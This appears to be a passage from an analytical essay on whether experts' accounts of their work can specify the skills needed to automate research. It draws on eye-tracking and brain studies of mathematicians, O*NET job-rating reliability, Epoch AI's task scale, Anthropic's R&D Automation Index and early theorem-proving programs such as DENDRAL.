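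Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion about skimming. They objected to the use of averages, which can hide it. A mathematician who reaches the last line after 10% of her reading time on three proofs and after 90% on three others has an average of 50%, although she may have skimmed the first three. When they examined each reading separately, they found many in which the mathematician's eyes had reached the last line early. On one of the proofs, they argued, half the mathematicians had finished a first read-through within 30% of their reading time.

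Inglis and Alcock (2013) replied in *Skimming* that averages can hide variety, but that Weber and Mejía-Ramos had misread the fixations. A reader who doesn't look at the last line until late can't have skimmed to the end first. But if the tracker records one early fixation on the last line, the reader may only have blinked or moved her head. In one of the readings that Weber and Mejía-Ramos had analysed in detail, the tracker recorded a look at the last line 0.6% of the way through the reading time. The reader next looked there at 51%, after going through the proof more or less in order. Stray fixations can only make a first look seem earlier than it was, so they would have made skimming appear more common than it was.

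Inglis and Alcock also objected that readings by the same person are not independent, so 72 readings by 12 people can't count as 72 separate pieces of evidence. They published plots of every fixation for all 12 mathematicians on the disputed proof. They judged that the fastest first read-through took about 30% of the total time, which seems slow for a skim.

They were right about the stray fixations, and the published plots are better evidence than either the averages or the first looks. But the proof had only eight lines, which a reader hardly needs to skim, and both sides accepted that mathematicians might read a longer proof differently.

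Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, asked ten mathematicians to each choose a research paper in their own field that they already planned to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long. The mathematicians read them on a screen as if they had to write a short review for a database, which meant understanding the main results without checking every step. Reading took between 17 and 65 minutes.

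Inglis and Alcock plotted every fixation and fitted a smooth curve to show where in the paper each person was reading over time. They counted a reading as a skim if the curve entered the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time. None of the ten readers skimmed by this definition. Five read roughly from beginning to end, and three did the same but then went back over certain sections. One got stuck in the introduction, and one spent much of the second half of the session making notes. They also examined the first self-contained argument in each paper line by line and found no skimming there either.

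The result is hard to reconcile with what mathematicians say, but it is less decisive than the statistics suggest. Inglis and Alcock calculate that finding no skims in ten readings would be almost impossible if the true rate were 92%. But 92% is the share of surveyed mathematicians who say they skim fairly often, which could be much higher than the share of readings that begin with a skim. If mathematicians skim one paper in five, there is about an 11% chance of finding no skims in ten readings. The study gives good reason to think they skim fewer than half of the papers they read, but it can't show much more than that.

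The smoothing could also have hidden a quick skim. Each part of the curve depends on about 30% of the fixations, so two minutes of leafing through a paper before forty minutes of reading would hardly affect the curve. Five of the plots did contain a few early fixations towards the end of the paper. Inglis and Alcock attribute these to people scrolling forward to the list of references, which is plausible, but they don't report asking the mathematicians. The mathematicians also had to page through the paper in order with the cursor keys, and they knew they were supposed to review it.

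Perhaps the two sides mean different things by skimming. Inglis and Alcock suggest that a mathematician might think of the whole hour as a skim, and read line by line only later or not at all. Studies of mathematicians in their usual surroundings offer some support for this. According to Greiffenhagen, a sociologist who studies how mathematicians check proofs, Barany and MacKenzie found that researchers look for key passages that might help with their own work rather than reading a paper from start to end. If so, the eye-tracking studies may have had people read in a way they rarely do.

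It therefore seems fairly clear that mathematicians who sit down to read a proof closely don't usually skim it first, and that at least one of them was mistaken about her own reading. It is much less clear that the 92% were wrong about how they read in general. Anyone using such accounts to list the skills mathematical work requires may have more trouble working out what "skim" means than whether mathematicians do it. "Skims for structure" could describe a two-minute glance at the section headings or an hour of skilfully selecting what to read, which make very different demands on the reader.

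### How mathematicians judge a proof

Mathematicians' account of proof also turns out to be a little too simple. A proof is supposed to follow from its assumptions by logic alone, so everyone competent should reach the same verdict on it. The education researchers Annie and John Selden wrote in 2003 that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about whether a proof is valid, but they hadn't tested any mathematicians.

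Weber gave the eight mathematicians in his study a student's five-line proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The student wrote n² = 3x, rewrote it as n·n = 3x, and concluded that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student didn't mention that fact. All eight mathematicians saw the gap and knew how to fill it. Five rejected the proof, all with some reservations. They were unsure what a student at that stage was allowed to take for granted.

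The same thing happened with the arguments in the first eye-tracking study. Five of the twelve mathematicians rejected a proof that the Seldens had presented as correct. One of them thought it had most of the right parts in the wrong order. The mathematicians split six to six on another argument, about a limit involving the number e. One who rejected it said that she bet it worked, but that she couldn't tell which definitions it started from, so she couldn't tell whether it assumed what it set out to prove.

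In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to evaluate a single argument in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a specific fault, while those who accepted it might have missed one.

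Still, the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% accepted each of two textbook proofs and more than 98% rejected an argument from examples alone. The mathematicians were divided over the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepting one that consisted of a picture. They also knew that many of their colleagues would disagree with them about these two.

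Mathematicians therefore seem to agree about errors and disagree about how much an author may leave unsaid. They may also agree about which of two arguments is better, even when they disagree about which arguments are acceptable. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to judge how well different proofs of the same proposition explained it, and found extremely high agreement. The mathematicians were comparing proofs and didn't have to say whether any of them was good enough, which may be why they agreed so closely about explanation, where one might expect more disagreement than about validity.

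A forecaster who lists "can tell whether a proof is valid" as a capability has combined two skills. One is finding false steps, and whether a step is false has a right answer. The other is deciding whether a gap is acceptable, which depends on who will read the proof and what they already know. Mathematicians learn to judge this from colleagues over many years.

Weber's recordings also show how mathematicians judge individual steps. His participants came to 225 statements they might have questioned, and accepted 122 of them at once without comment. The recordings don't show how they made these judgements, most of which were probably a kind of quick recognition that thinking aloud can't capture. In another 77 cases the mathematicians hesitated and then convinced themselves. They proved the step in only 15 of these, gave an informal reason in 33, and just tried examples in 19. One participant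 accepted a claim about 3 raised to any even power after working out that 3² + 1 is 10.

Checking one example doesn't prove a general statement, so a mathematician giving the official account of proof would be unlikely to mention it. But when Weber and Mejia-Ramos asked their nine interviewees whether examples ever made them more confident that a proof was correct, all nine emphatically said yes. The interviews and the recordings agree here, although they come from different people. Unlike the claim about skimming, this admission doesn't make mathematicians look more methodical than they are, so they had little reason to make it up. Still, all nine mentioned it only when asked specifically.

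### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Psychologists can't observe Poincaré's insight as he boarded the omnibus, but they have filmed other mathematicians having ideas. A blackboard is useful for this because the notes stay in view, and a camera can record which ones the mathematician looks at, points to or changes.

Marghetis and Núñez (2013), in *The Motion Behind the Symbols*, studied the gestures of mathematics graduate students filmed working in pairs on a proof. The formal definition of a continuous function only relates small differences in one quantity to small differences in another, with no reference to movement. But when the students talked about continuity, their hands tended to trace smooth paths through the air. This fits Einstein's remark that some of his mental images were muscular. The students were talking to a partner, though, so the gestures may have helped them explain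 an idea without helping them think of it.

In *The complex system of mathematical creativity*, Marghetis, Samson and Landy (2019) tracked how experts used what they had written. The experts' attention came in bursts, in which they returned repeatedly to one cluster of formulas and diagrams before shifting to another. The finished proof runs from the first line to the last and does not show this pattern.

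For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) filmed a few highly trained mathematicians trying to prove unfamiliar theorems. They recorded each shift of attention from one thing on the board to another, and each time someone announced an insight by saying something like "aha" or "I see".

Tabatabaeian and colleagues then measured how predictable the shifts were. Suppose a mathematician nearly always looks from a certain diagram back to the equation beside it. If she does so again, the shift is unsurprising, but if she turns to a formula in the far corner that she has ignored for ten minutes, it is very surprising. Information theory measures this surprise in bits. A shift with a probability of one in two carries one bit, and one with a probability of one in sixteen carries four. In the minutes before an announced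 insight, the mathematicians' shifts became less predictable. The researchers borrowed the idea from work on abrupt changes in natural systems such as ecosystems, where unusual fluctuations can come before a collapse.

The mathematicians' behaviour was changing before they had anything to report, as with the children in Siegler and Stern's study who used a shortcut before they could describe it. Mathematicians who say that an idea came to them suddenly may well be right about how it felt, but the finding counts against any further claim that nothing they were doing had led up to it.

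But a change that comes before an insight need not cause it. People may start looking around the board because their current approach has failed, and many such searches probably lead nowhere. To judge how well the change predicts an insight, one would need to know how often it occurs without an insight following. The timing also depends on self-report. The mathematicians may have had an idea some seconds before they said "aha", and may have had others they did not mention. The sample was small, though each person supplied many observations. The study does not cover ideas that arrive after a night's sleep or on a journey, which Poincaré and Hadamard found most remarkable.

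### Einstein's remark and the brain

Amalric and Dehaene (2016) tested a claim close to Einstein's remark in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of similar standing using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants heard statements from advanced algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and others on non-mathematical subjects. After each, they had about four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless.

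When the mathematicians thought about meaningful mathematical statements, activity rose in parts of the parietal, frontal and lower temporal regions on both sides of the brain. Much the same regions responded when they saw numbers or formulas. The non-mathematical statements activated different regions, including areas associated with language and general knowledge. Once the mathematicians had heard the mathematical statements and begun to reflect on them, the classical language areas showed little activity. This held for all four branches of mathematics, including algebra, which one might expect to be the most like language.

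The result supports a modest version of what Einstein wrote. A mathematician can judge a difficult statement without relying much on the brain areas that process sentences, so Einstein could well have been right that much of his thinking was without words. The result also suggests that when mathematicians struggle to put their reasoning into words, the reasoning may not have been in words to begin with.

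Activity in the parietal regions doesn't confirm his description of images, because the same regions deal with both quantity and space. It can't show whether someone is picturing a shape, comparing sizes or doing something that has no everyday name. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) later found activity in a similar network in three blind mathematicians, so the network evidently doesn't depend on visual experience.

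Judging a statement in four seconds is also very different from inventing a theory over several years. The mathematicians probably knew some of the statements well enough to recognise them as true without fresh reasoning. Einstein was describing how he arrived at new ideas, a process no scanner has recorded in anyone, and he said that words came in later, when he had to communicate them. The mathematicians in the study had also learned every term in the statements through years of lectures, books and conversation, so the lack of activity in their language areas during those four seconds doesn't mean that they could have learned mathematics without words.

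## Lists of research tasks and how they are rated

Estimating how much of mathematicians' work a machine could do requires a written list of the tasks involved. Economists usually take such lists from O\*NET, the US government's jobs database. According to Epoch AI, they have used it to estimate how many American workers language models might affect, to forecast AI's effect on economic growth and to design AI benchmarks. Most of the figures in O\*NET are averages of workers' answers to a questionnaire, or of what analysts inferred from those answers, rather than direct measurements.

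### How O\*NET turns answers into scores

O\*NET starts with a draft list of tasks for each job. People who do the job, or experts who know it well, say which tasks belong to it, how often they come up and how important they are. They also rate general activities, such as analysing data, and answer questions about working conditions. Trained analysts who don't do the job read the results and rate how much the job relies on each of a standard set of skills and abilities. The skill ratings therefore depend on an analyst's inference, whereas the task information comes fairly directly from workers.

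Raters mark importance from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). O\*NET averages the marks and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (average − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

An average of 4 therefore becomes 75. *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, a page on the careers website VaView, lists what appear to be O\*NET's scores for that job. Critical thinking, complex problem solving and judgement all score 75, and active listening and reading comprehension score 68.75. The decimals make the ratings look more precise than they are. The gap between 75 and 68.75 is a quarter of a point on the original scale. If eight analysts rated each skill, as is usual for O\*NET, the gap could arise from just two of them marking active listening one point lower.

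### Fifteen tasks for a computer scientist

O\*NET has no entry for AI researchers. The closest entry is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, for which O\*NET OnLine lists 15 tasks. The grouping below is not O\*NET's, and the task wording is shortened.

| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical | Analyse problems to develop hardware and software solutions; apply theory to create new technology; design computers and software; build mathematical models of problems |
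| Projects | Assess whether plans are feasible; join multidisciplinary projects; ask users and others what computing they need |
| Maintenance | Keep networks running and secure |
| Management | Assign tasks; meet managers and vendors; set organisational goals; set performance standards; direct daily operations; help with hiring and training; manage budgets |

None of the tasks mentions an experiment, a hypothesis or a paper, and the seven management tasks could apply to the head of almost any computing department. Epoch AI considers the first task on the list too vague, since nearly everything an AI engineer does involves software. If a forecaster asks whether AI can "apply theory to create new technology", the answer depends on whether this means inventing a new kind of neural network or adapting an old one to a new use. Epoch AI doesn't really blame O\*NET's designers, who had to cover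 the whole economy and did so before language models existed.

The entry also covers many people who don't do AI research. About 40,300 Americans held the job in 2024, and presumably few of them worked at leading AI companies. The entry's software list puts PyTorch, which AI researchers use to build neural networks, under database tools. If the entry ranks skills by importance, as O\*NET OnLine normally does, using scientific methods to solve problems comes 16th out of 21, below time management. Among the abilities, seeing details at close range ranks two places above originality.

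The labels can mislead as well. In O\*NET's data, 36% of respondents said they make decisions that affect other people or their employer's money or reputation less often than once a month. A forecaster who saw only that question's label, "frequency of decision making", could conclude that computer scientists rarely make decisions of any kind. But VaView shows that making decisions and solving problems scores 91.25 for importance.

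### How far raters agree

A badly chosen list of tasks can still have trustworthy ratings, so the list and its ratings need separate checks. Dierdorff and Wilson (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies of jobs such as police officer, aircraft mechanic and insurance agent. Reliability here is a form of consistency, equal to 1 if ratings of the same job rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

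When different people rated the same job, reliability averaged .77 for specific tasks and .61 for general activities, such as supervising other people's work. Both figures look respectable, but they come from studies that often pooled a great many raters. The average of a large group can be stable even if its members hardly agree. If any two people's ratings correlate at *r*, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

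*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, when *r* is only .10, averaging five people's ratings gives a reliability of .36, and averaging 25 people's gives .74. A forecaster who interviews five researchers can expect a reliability much closer to .36.

Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula to estimate what each study would have found if they had all used the same number of raters and lists of the same length.

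| Length of list | Tasks, 5 raters | General activities, 5 raters | Tasks, 25 raters | General activities, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | .31 | .38 | .57 | .52 |
| 200 items | .42 | .44 | .67 | .60 |
| 300 items | .49 | .47 | .73 | .65 |

With 25 raters, task ratings are the more reliable, but with five raters and a list of 100 or 200 items they are slightly less reliable. The adjustment also reverses the order of workers and analysts. In the raw averages, workers rate tasks more reliably than analysts (.77 against .63), but with five raters and 100 items, the figure is .39 for workers and .76 for analysts. There were only ten estimates for analysts, though.

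The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, but Dierdorff and Wilson admit this may not be true. If two researchers with the same job title do different work, their ratings should differ. The same problem arose when investigators pooled several experts' steps into one list and counted differences between the experts as omissions.

Workers' ratings also change when they rate the same tasks a second time. The reliability of these repeated ratings was .73 for importance but only .49 for difficulty. The lower figure matters for identifying which parts of research are hard, but it comes from seven estimates, and after the adjustment, difficulty ratings are about as reliable as importance ratings.

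Dierdorff and Wilson included only activities that an observer could in principle check, and left out ratings of skills and abilities. A Virginia Tech thesis on those ratings, *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* (2003), begins by noting that little was known about their reliability or validity. Dierdorff and Wilson couldn't test whether the ratings of activities were accurate either, because too few studies had compared them with any other measure. They suggest that such studies either hadn't been done or had produced disappointing results that went unpublished.

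### Claiming work that doesn't exist

Workers' ratings can agree and still be wrong if most workers err in the same direction. In *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004) ran a field experiment to look for such an error. They suspected that people exaggerate the demands of their jobs because having a demanding job makes them look good.

The final sample was 431 clerical workers at a large public organisation in the United States. About half, chosen at random, received a list of tasks, such as recording phone messages. The others received the same list with "ability to" before every item. They all marked which items were part of their job and rated how often each came up, how important it was and whether a new employee would need it.

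The two extra words made a clear difference. The survey divided the job into 12 parts, and in 11 of them workers claimed more abilities than tasks. The gap was widest for teamwork, where the average worker claimed eight of the ten abilities but about five of the ten matching tasks.

Morgeson and colleagues also included 14 invented items that no worker should have claimed. These included checking documents against "MLA standards" and using a computer for "fundamental analysis", neither of which existed at the organisation. On average, workers claimed one invented task and two invented abilities.

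Anderson, Warner and Spencer had tried invented items in 1984, and Green and Stutzman in 1986. Morgeson and colleagues report that both groups found an alarming number of people who claimed the invented items. Green and Stutzman treated such claims as a sign of carelessness, whereas Anderson's group treated them as exaggeration. Carelessness may well explain some of the invented tasks that the clerical workers claimed. It doesn't easily explain why they claimed twice as many invented abilities as invented tasks, because the lists were assigned to workers at random.

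Common ways of analysing the ratings can hide the inflation. Suppose a worker claims three tasks and rates each 3 for importance, the top mark. Asked about abilities, she claims the same three and adds two doubtful ones, which she rates 1. Her total rises from 9 to 11, but her average falls from 3 to 2.2. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude she was more modest about her abilities than about her tasks.

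To check that the job didn't simply require more abilities than tasks, Morgeson and colleagues gave the survey, without the invented items, to 36 supervisors and 12 trained analysts, who had no personal stake in making the job look demanding. They rated abilities and tasks almost identically. The group was so small that any one comparison had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But the average difference was close to zero, which is more persuasive than the lack of significant results.

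The workers may have been exaggerating, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Some may have read "ability to" as a question about what they could do, and truthfully reported abilities that the job didn't require. Morgeson and colleagues had told them to rate the job, but people don't always follow instructions. Either way, the answers would mislead anyone who used them to list what the job requires.

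Researchers may inflate their answers more than the clerical workers did. The clerical workers' tasks were mostly visible to colleagues, and the workers knew the survey was only for updating examinations. Morgeson and colleagues expect more inflation where the work is mental and the respondent has something at stake. Researchers are in roughly that position when a forecaster asks them whether AI could replace them, though nobody seems to have run the experiment on them.

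The workers also rated broad statements, each covering all the tasks in one part of the job as a single "competence". On average, they rated these as more frequent and more important than the separate items. Someone who never checks legal references can skip that item on a list, but has no way to exclude it when rating a broad statement about preparing documents. "Research taste" is similarly broad, so asking researchers how important it is will probably produce a higher rating than asking separately about choosing a baseline, stopping a failing project and distrusting a surprising result.

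### What makes a task easier to rate

Researchers who are asked about a task only have to report whether they did it, and a colleague could often check the answer. If they are asked about an ability, they have to judge what made the work possible. Nisbett and Wilson found people making this sort of causal judgement from general theories. Claiming an ability is also more flattering than claiming a task, and the claim is harder to contradict.

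Much of this advantage depends on the task being visible. "Notice when a result looks wrong" is phrased as a task, but an observer can't see whether someone has done it, and the researcher may not know how often she fails to. Rewriting a list of abilities as a list of tasks therefore helps less in research than in office work. It probably works well for launching a training run, but badly for deciding that a result is too good to be true.

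Morgeson and colleagues suggest showing workers which tasks each ability is meant to support, so that they rate the ability with specific work in mind. They also recommend checking workers' ratings against those of supervisors and analysts. Supervisors and analysts have less reason to exaggerate the job's demands, but in research they may also know less about what the job involves.

### Is research mostly reasoning?

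In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, used O\*NET to challenge the idea that research consists largely of abstract reasoning. They analysed the tasks of research jobs in a conversation with GPT-4.5, a language model, and concluded that much of the work involves handling physical objects or acting with considerable independence. They argued that to automate research fully, AI would probably have to use ordinary computer programs, coordinate with people, see long projects through and carry out physical experiments. An AI that could do all this could also do many jobs that are more routine, so they expected AI to automate many of those jobs before research.

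Because they used tasks, they avoided the inflation that Morgeson and colleagues found in ratings of abilities. If they had asked scientists how important reasoning is, the ratings would probably have been high regardless of its actual importance. But they still had to infer what each task requires, and O\*NET's descriptions contain little information about that. For example, a sentence about analysing problems doesn't show whether the analysis takes originality or a standard method. The model that made the inferences had presumably learned about research largely from what people have written about it, so it may have reproduced the popular picture of each task.

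A count of tasks also depends on how finely someone has divided the work. In the entry for computer scientists, four of the 15 tasks, or 27%, are mainly technical. If O\*NET had split each of those four into five more specific tasks and left the rest alone, the figure would be 20 out of 31, or 65%, for the same job. Weighting the tasks by importance or hours would give different figures again.

Omissions could bias the result toward the conclusion that Erdil and Barnett favour. The surgeons who taught an emergency procedure left out more of their decisions than of their actions. If scientists do the same when they describe their jobs, the tasks in O\*NET will under-represent reasoning. Tasks that look physical may also involve reasoning. For example, a physicist adjusting the thread that holds a sapphire crystal is also working out where the energy is leaking.

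Economists often calculate a job's exposure to AI as a weighted average of how much AI improves each task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks they are almost certainly wrong, for most real jobs, to assume that the effect on the job rises in proportion to that average. In research, faster coding might make little difference if every project still waited for someone to choose the next experiment.

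So O\*NET provides weak support for the claim that reasoning is a small part of research. It provides better support for the claim that full automation takes more than reasoning, which is true if some necessary tasks involve something else, and even a crude list can show that. The importance of physical tasks depends on the field. A chemist has to handle materials, but most AI experiments run on computers, and the only plainly physical work in O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is designing and maintaining hardware.

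### Sixty tasks and a scale from 0 to 5

In June 2026, Epoch AI's researchers published their own list of sixty-odd tasks, which they drew from earlier literature and brainstorming. They sorted the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, for running things, contains monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping finished models available to users. They decided against organising the list by the stages of building a model because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times.

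They then rated how far current AI automates each task. The last column of the table below applies their scale to a hypothetical case in which a researcher finds out why a training run failed.

| Rating | AI's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | She works alone |
| 1 | Marginal | She asks AI what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists | AI plots the curves, and she does most of the work and checks everything |
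| 3 | Collaborates | AI runs the tests she specifies, and she decides what they mean |
| 4 | Leads | She asks for the cause, AI investigates and proposes a fix, and she approves it |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI notices the failure, finds the cause and restarts the run |

The scale describes who does the work, not how good the result is or how much time anyone saves. A task could rate 4 because AI does it very well, or because the company accepts a mediocre result for something unimportant. A task could rate 1 because nobody has yet tried giving more of it to AI. The steps may not be equal, so average ratings would be hard to interpret. Going from 4 to 5 means removing the person, which could be much harder than going from 1 to 2.

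Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and asks AI researchers to correct them. Its own researchers rated the tasks, and Dierdorff and Wilson's results suggest how unstable ratings from a handful of people can be. In that analysis, trained analysts gave much more stable ratings than workers did, but they rated established jobs with instruments that others had tested.

How Epoch AI divided the work also affects what we can learn from its list. Its researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that involve taste more finely because people disagree about them. Both choices are reasonable for seeing how far AI has progressed. But Epoch AI also hopes that forecasters will track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. That fraction would partly reflect the researchers' expectations about AI, and splitting one judgement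 about taste into four tasks makes that judgement count four times as much.

A list drawn from literature and brainstorming can also miss work that papers leave out, such as failed runs and informal help from a colleague, and work that AI companies keep secret. David Owen's interviews with AI researchers also produced a list of obstacles to automation, but he gave feedback on the new list, so agreement between the two wouldn't be independent confirmation.

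### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research, using Slack messages and other internal records. It calls the resulting measure, the R&D Automation Index, a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reached level 4 ("leads") for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but it did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

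The figure of more than 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely and fit the pieces together. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They may be, but the index measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. If researchers give AI analyses they would otherwise have skipped, AI's share rises even though the important experiments finish no sooner.

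Unlike survey answers, these records date from the time of the work, so the figure for February doesn't depend on what anyone remembered in August. But they cover some kinds of work much better than others. AI agents typically log everything they do, while a researcher may settle the direction of a project over lunch and write two lines about it afterwards. This would make AI's share of the work look too large. The records could also understate AI's share, because people may not mention in a message that AI wrote the code. Finding out which error is larger would require observing some of the same work in another way, such as by following a few researchers for a week.

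The meaning of the 26% also depends on what is being counted. A quarter of the tasks could take up much less than a quarter of the hours, and neither figure would measure how much of the success depended on those tasks. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If an index counted each piece of agents' work equally, a company could raise AI's share by giving its agents thousands of small jobs, even if its researchers' work didn't change.

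Anthropic mostly used its own models to make the ratings. It could hardly have asked people to read so many records, and a model can apply the same instructions to each one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced and the lack of a standard method. A model might credit an agent with leading a task because the agent wrote a long and confident summary, when a person had made the decisive suggestion in a meeting. The clerical workers who inflated their answers had a stake in how their jobs looked. Anthropic also has a stake because it sells Claude, although it has also argued publicly for slowing AI development.

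The rise from under 1% to 26% seems too large to be an artifact of the ratings, unless the standard changed. But it could exaggerate the improvement. If a quarter of the work was just below the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it across by August. The figures for level 3 and above are less affected, but they are already over 90% and have little room to rise. Publishing the whole distribution for every month would help, as would having researchers rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

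Outsiders can't yet make these checks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose collecting measures that don't require anyone to judge who led a task. These include how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital, such as computing equipment, rather than staff. If AI were taking over a large share of the work, researchers should be spending their time differently, whatever level a model assigns to their messages.

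## Whether a machine needs the skills a human uses

Epoch AI's task list and Anthropic's index both start from the work people do and assess how much of it AI has taken over. A machine that did research well might divide the work differently or skip some of it. So even if researchers described their work perfectly, a forecaster would still have to show that a machine needs the skills they described.

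### One way of getting a result

Suppose the researcher who traced a failed training run from its error curve gives a flawless account. It shows that reading the curve, together with everything else she knew, was enough to find the fault. The forecaster can't conclude from it that every system must read curves to find such faults, because it describes only one method. Comparing her with colleagues who can't read curves doesn't help much either. If they all fail, it may be because they share her slow arithmetic, small short-term memory and eight-hour day, and a machine without these limits may not need the skill.

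One machine that finds the fault without reading curves is enough to refute the forecaster's claim that a machine must read them. A machine that can't read curves and fails to find the fault supports the claim only weakly, because the next one may succeed without reading them.

*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes two approaches to writing programs that prove theorems. The older approach copies people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, studied how they themselves proved theorems in logic and built their rules of thumb into the Logic Theory Machine of 1956. Later, Alan Robinson introduced *resolution*, a single rule designed for computers. From "A or B" and "not-A or C", it derives "B or C". A resolution program rewrites every statement in a standard form and applies the rule repeatedly. People often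 find the resulting proofs difficult or impossible to follow, but the programs were so much more effective that most researchers stopped copying people.

In 1996 William McCune used another search program to prove the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for six decades. The search took eight days of computer time. Ganesalingam and Gowers see the proof as a series of rather arbitrary steps, with no sign along the way that the search was getting closer to a proof. Someone forecasting from mathematicians' accounts of discovery would have expected a program to need several skills that this one lacked.

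### What the problem itself requires

Some requirements come from the problem and apply to anything that solves it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If it could discard all but three moves at each step, about 3.5 billion sequences would remain, and it would finish in under four seconds. Any system that finds such proofs has to narrow the options somehow, whether or not it has anything like a mathematician's intuition.

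A machine that produces long arguments may not need to be able to check them itself. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, a 100-step argument is right throughout only about 37% of the time. The machine therefore needs either extremely reliable steps or some way to find errors, but a proof-checking program, an experiment or a person could find them.

The history of theorem proving also supports this reply. Resolution programs had enormous difficulty with some problems that people find easy, and irrelevant facts could make the programs perform worse. In the 1970s Woody Bledsoe, who had worked on resolution, replaced it with methods closer to a mathematician's, and his programs then solved some of these problems easily. Faster search had helped, but programs still had to choose what to search.

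*Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld's review of research on mathematical problem-solving, describes another requirement that people and programs share. During the 1970s, education researchers found that students need to keep track of whether an approach is working. AI researchers found that their programs, as they grew more complicated, also had to manage time and effort. One program, NOAH, dealt with the order in which to carry out the steps of a plan. For example, a person or robot told to paint a ladder and a ceiling should paint the ceiling first, because the ladder can't be used while its paint is wet.

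People and programs both had to put errands in order, but they didn't have to do it in the same way. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could finish in a day. The people's planning was largely opportunistic. They might settle a detail, notice that it ruled out something later, and then revise the whole plan. Most planning programs of the time were much more orderly, so an accurate account of how people planned would have been a poor specification for them.

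A forecaster can state a requirement that comes from the problem without mentioning how anyone thinks, as in "cut the options to a number you can try". Even such a requirement can depend on how much computing is available and what counts as success. For example, a problem small enough to search completely requires no selection.

### DENDRAL and its chemists

Building a program from an expert's account tests how complete the account is. A student may use common sense to fill in a step the expert left out, but a program has only what its builders put into it, so a missing step tends to produce a wrong answer.

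An early example was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford University in 1965, partly because Lederberg wanted a way to identify unknown compounds on Mars. Lindsay, Buchanan and two colleagues (1993), all of whom had worked on the project, look back on it in *DENDRAL*. The program's task was to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments, and sorts the fragments by mass. The chemist then has to guess which molecule would break up in that way.

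DENDRAL first used the spectrum to infer constraints, such as a group of atoms the molecule had to contain. It then generated every arrangement of the atoms that obeyed these constraints and the rules of chemical bonding. Finally, it predicted how each candidate would break up and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the spectrum.

The builders got a version running with Lederberg's knowledge before they showed it to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry. He saw at once how badly it performed, and they asked him what he knew about the problem that the program lacked. One of his chemists, Alan Duffield, then worked with the programmer Bruce Buchanan almost daily. Putting the necessary chemistry into the program took thousands of hours.

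When DENDRAL's answer was a molecule that no chemist would believe, the programmers knew what to ask Duffield about, and his explanation of the mistake could supply a rule that he might never have mentioned in an ordinary interview. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study hadn't known what to ask about.

Lindsay and colleagues also used DENDRAL to check chemists' published reasoning. They took about a dozen papers that worked out a chemical structure, entered the constraints each paper gave, and had the program list every structure that satisfied them. It often found others besides the published one. Yet later experiments showed that the chemists had been right in all but one case. If they had relied only on the published constraints, they should have been wrong more often. They were probably using other knowledge, which they either left out of the paper or couldn't have expressed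 in the program's terms. This was an informal study of a few papers, but it tests whether an account is complete more directly than most interviews do, because it shows how many structures the stated reasons fail to rule out.

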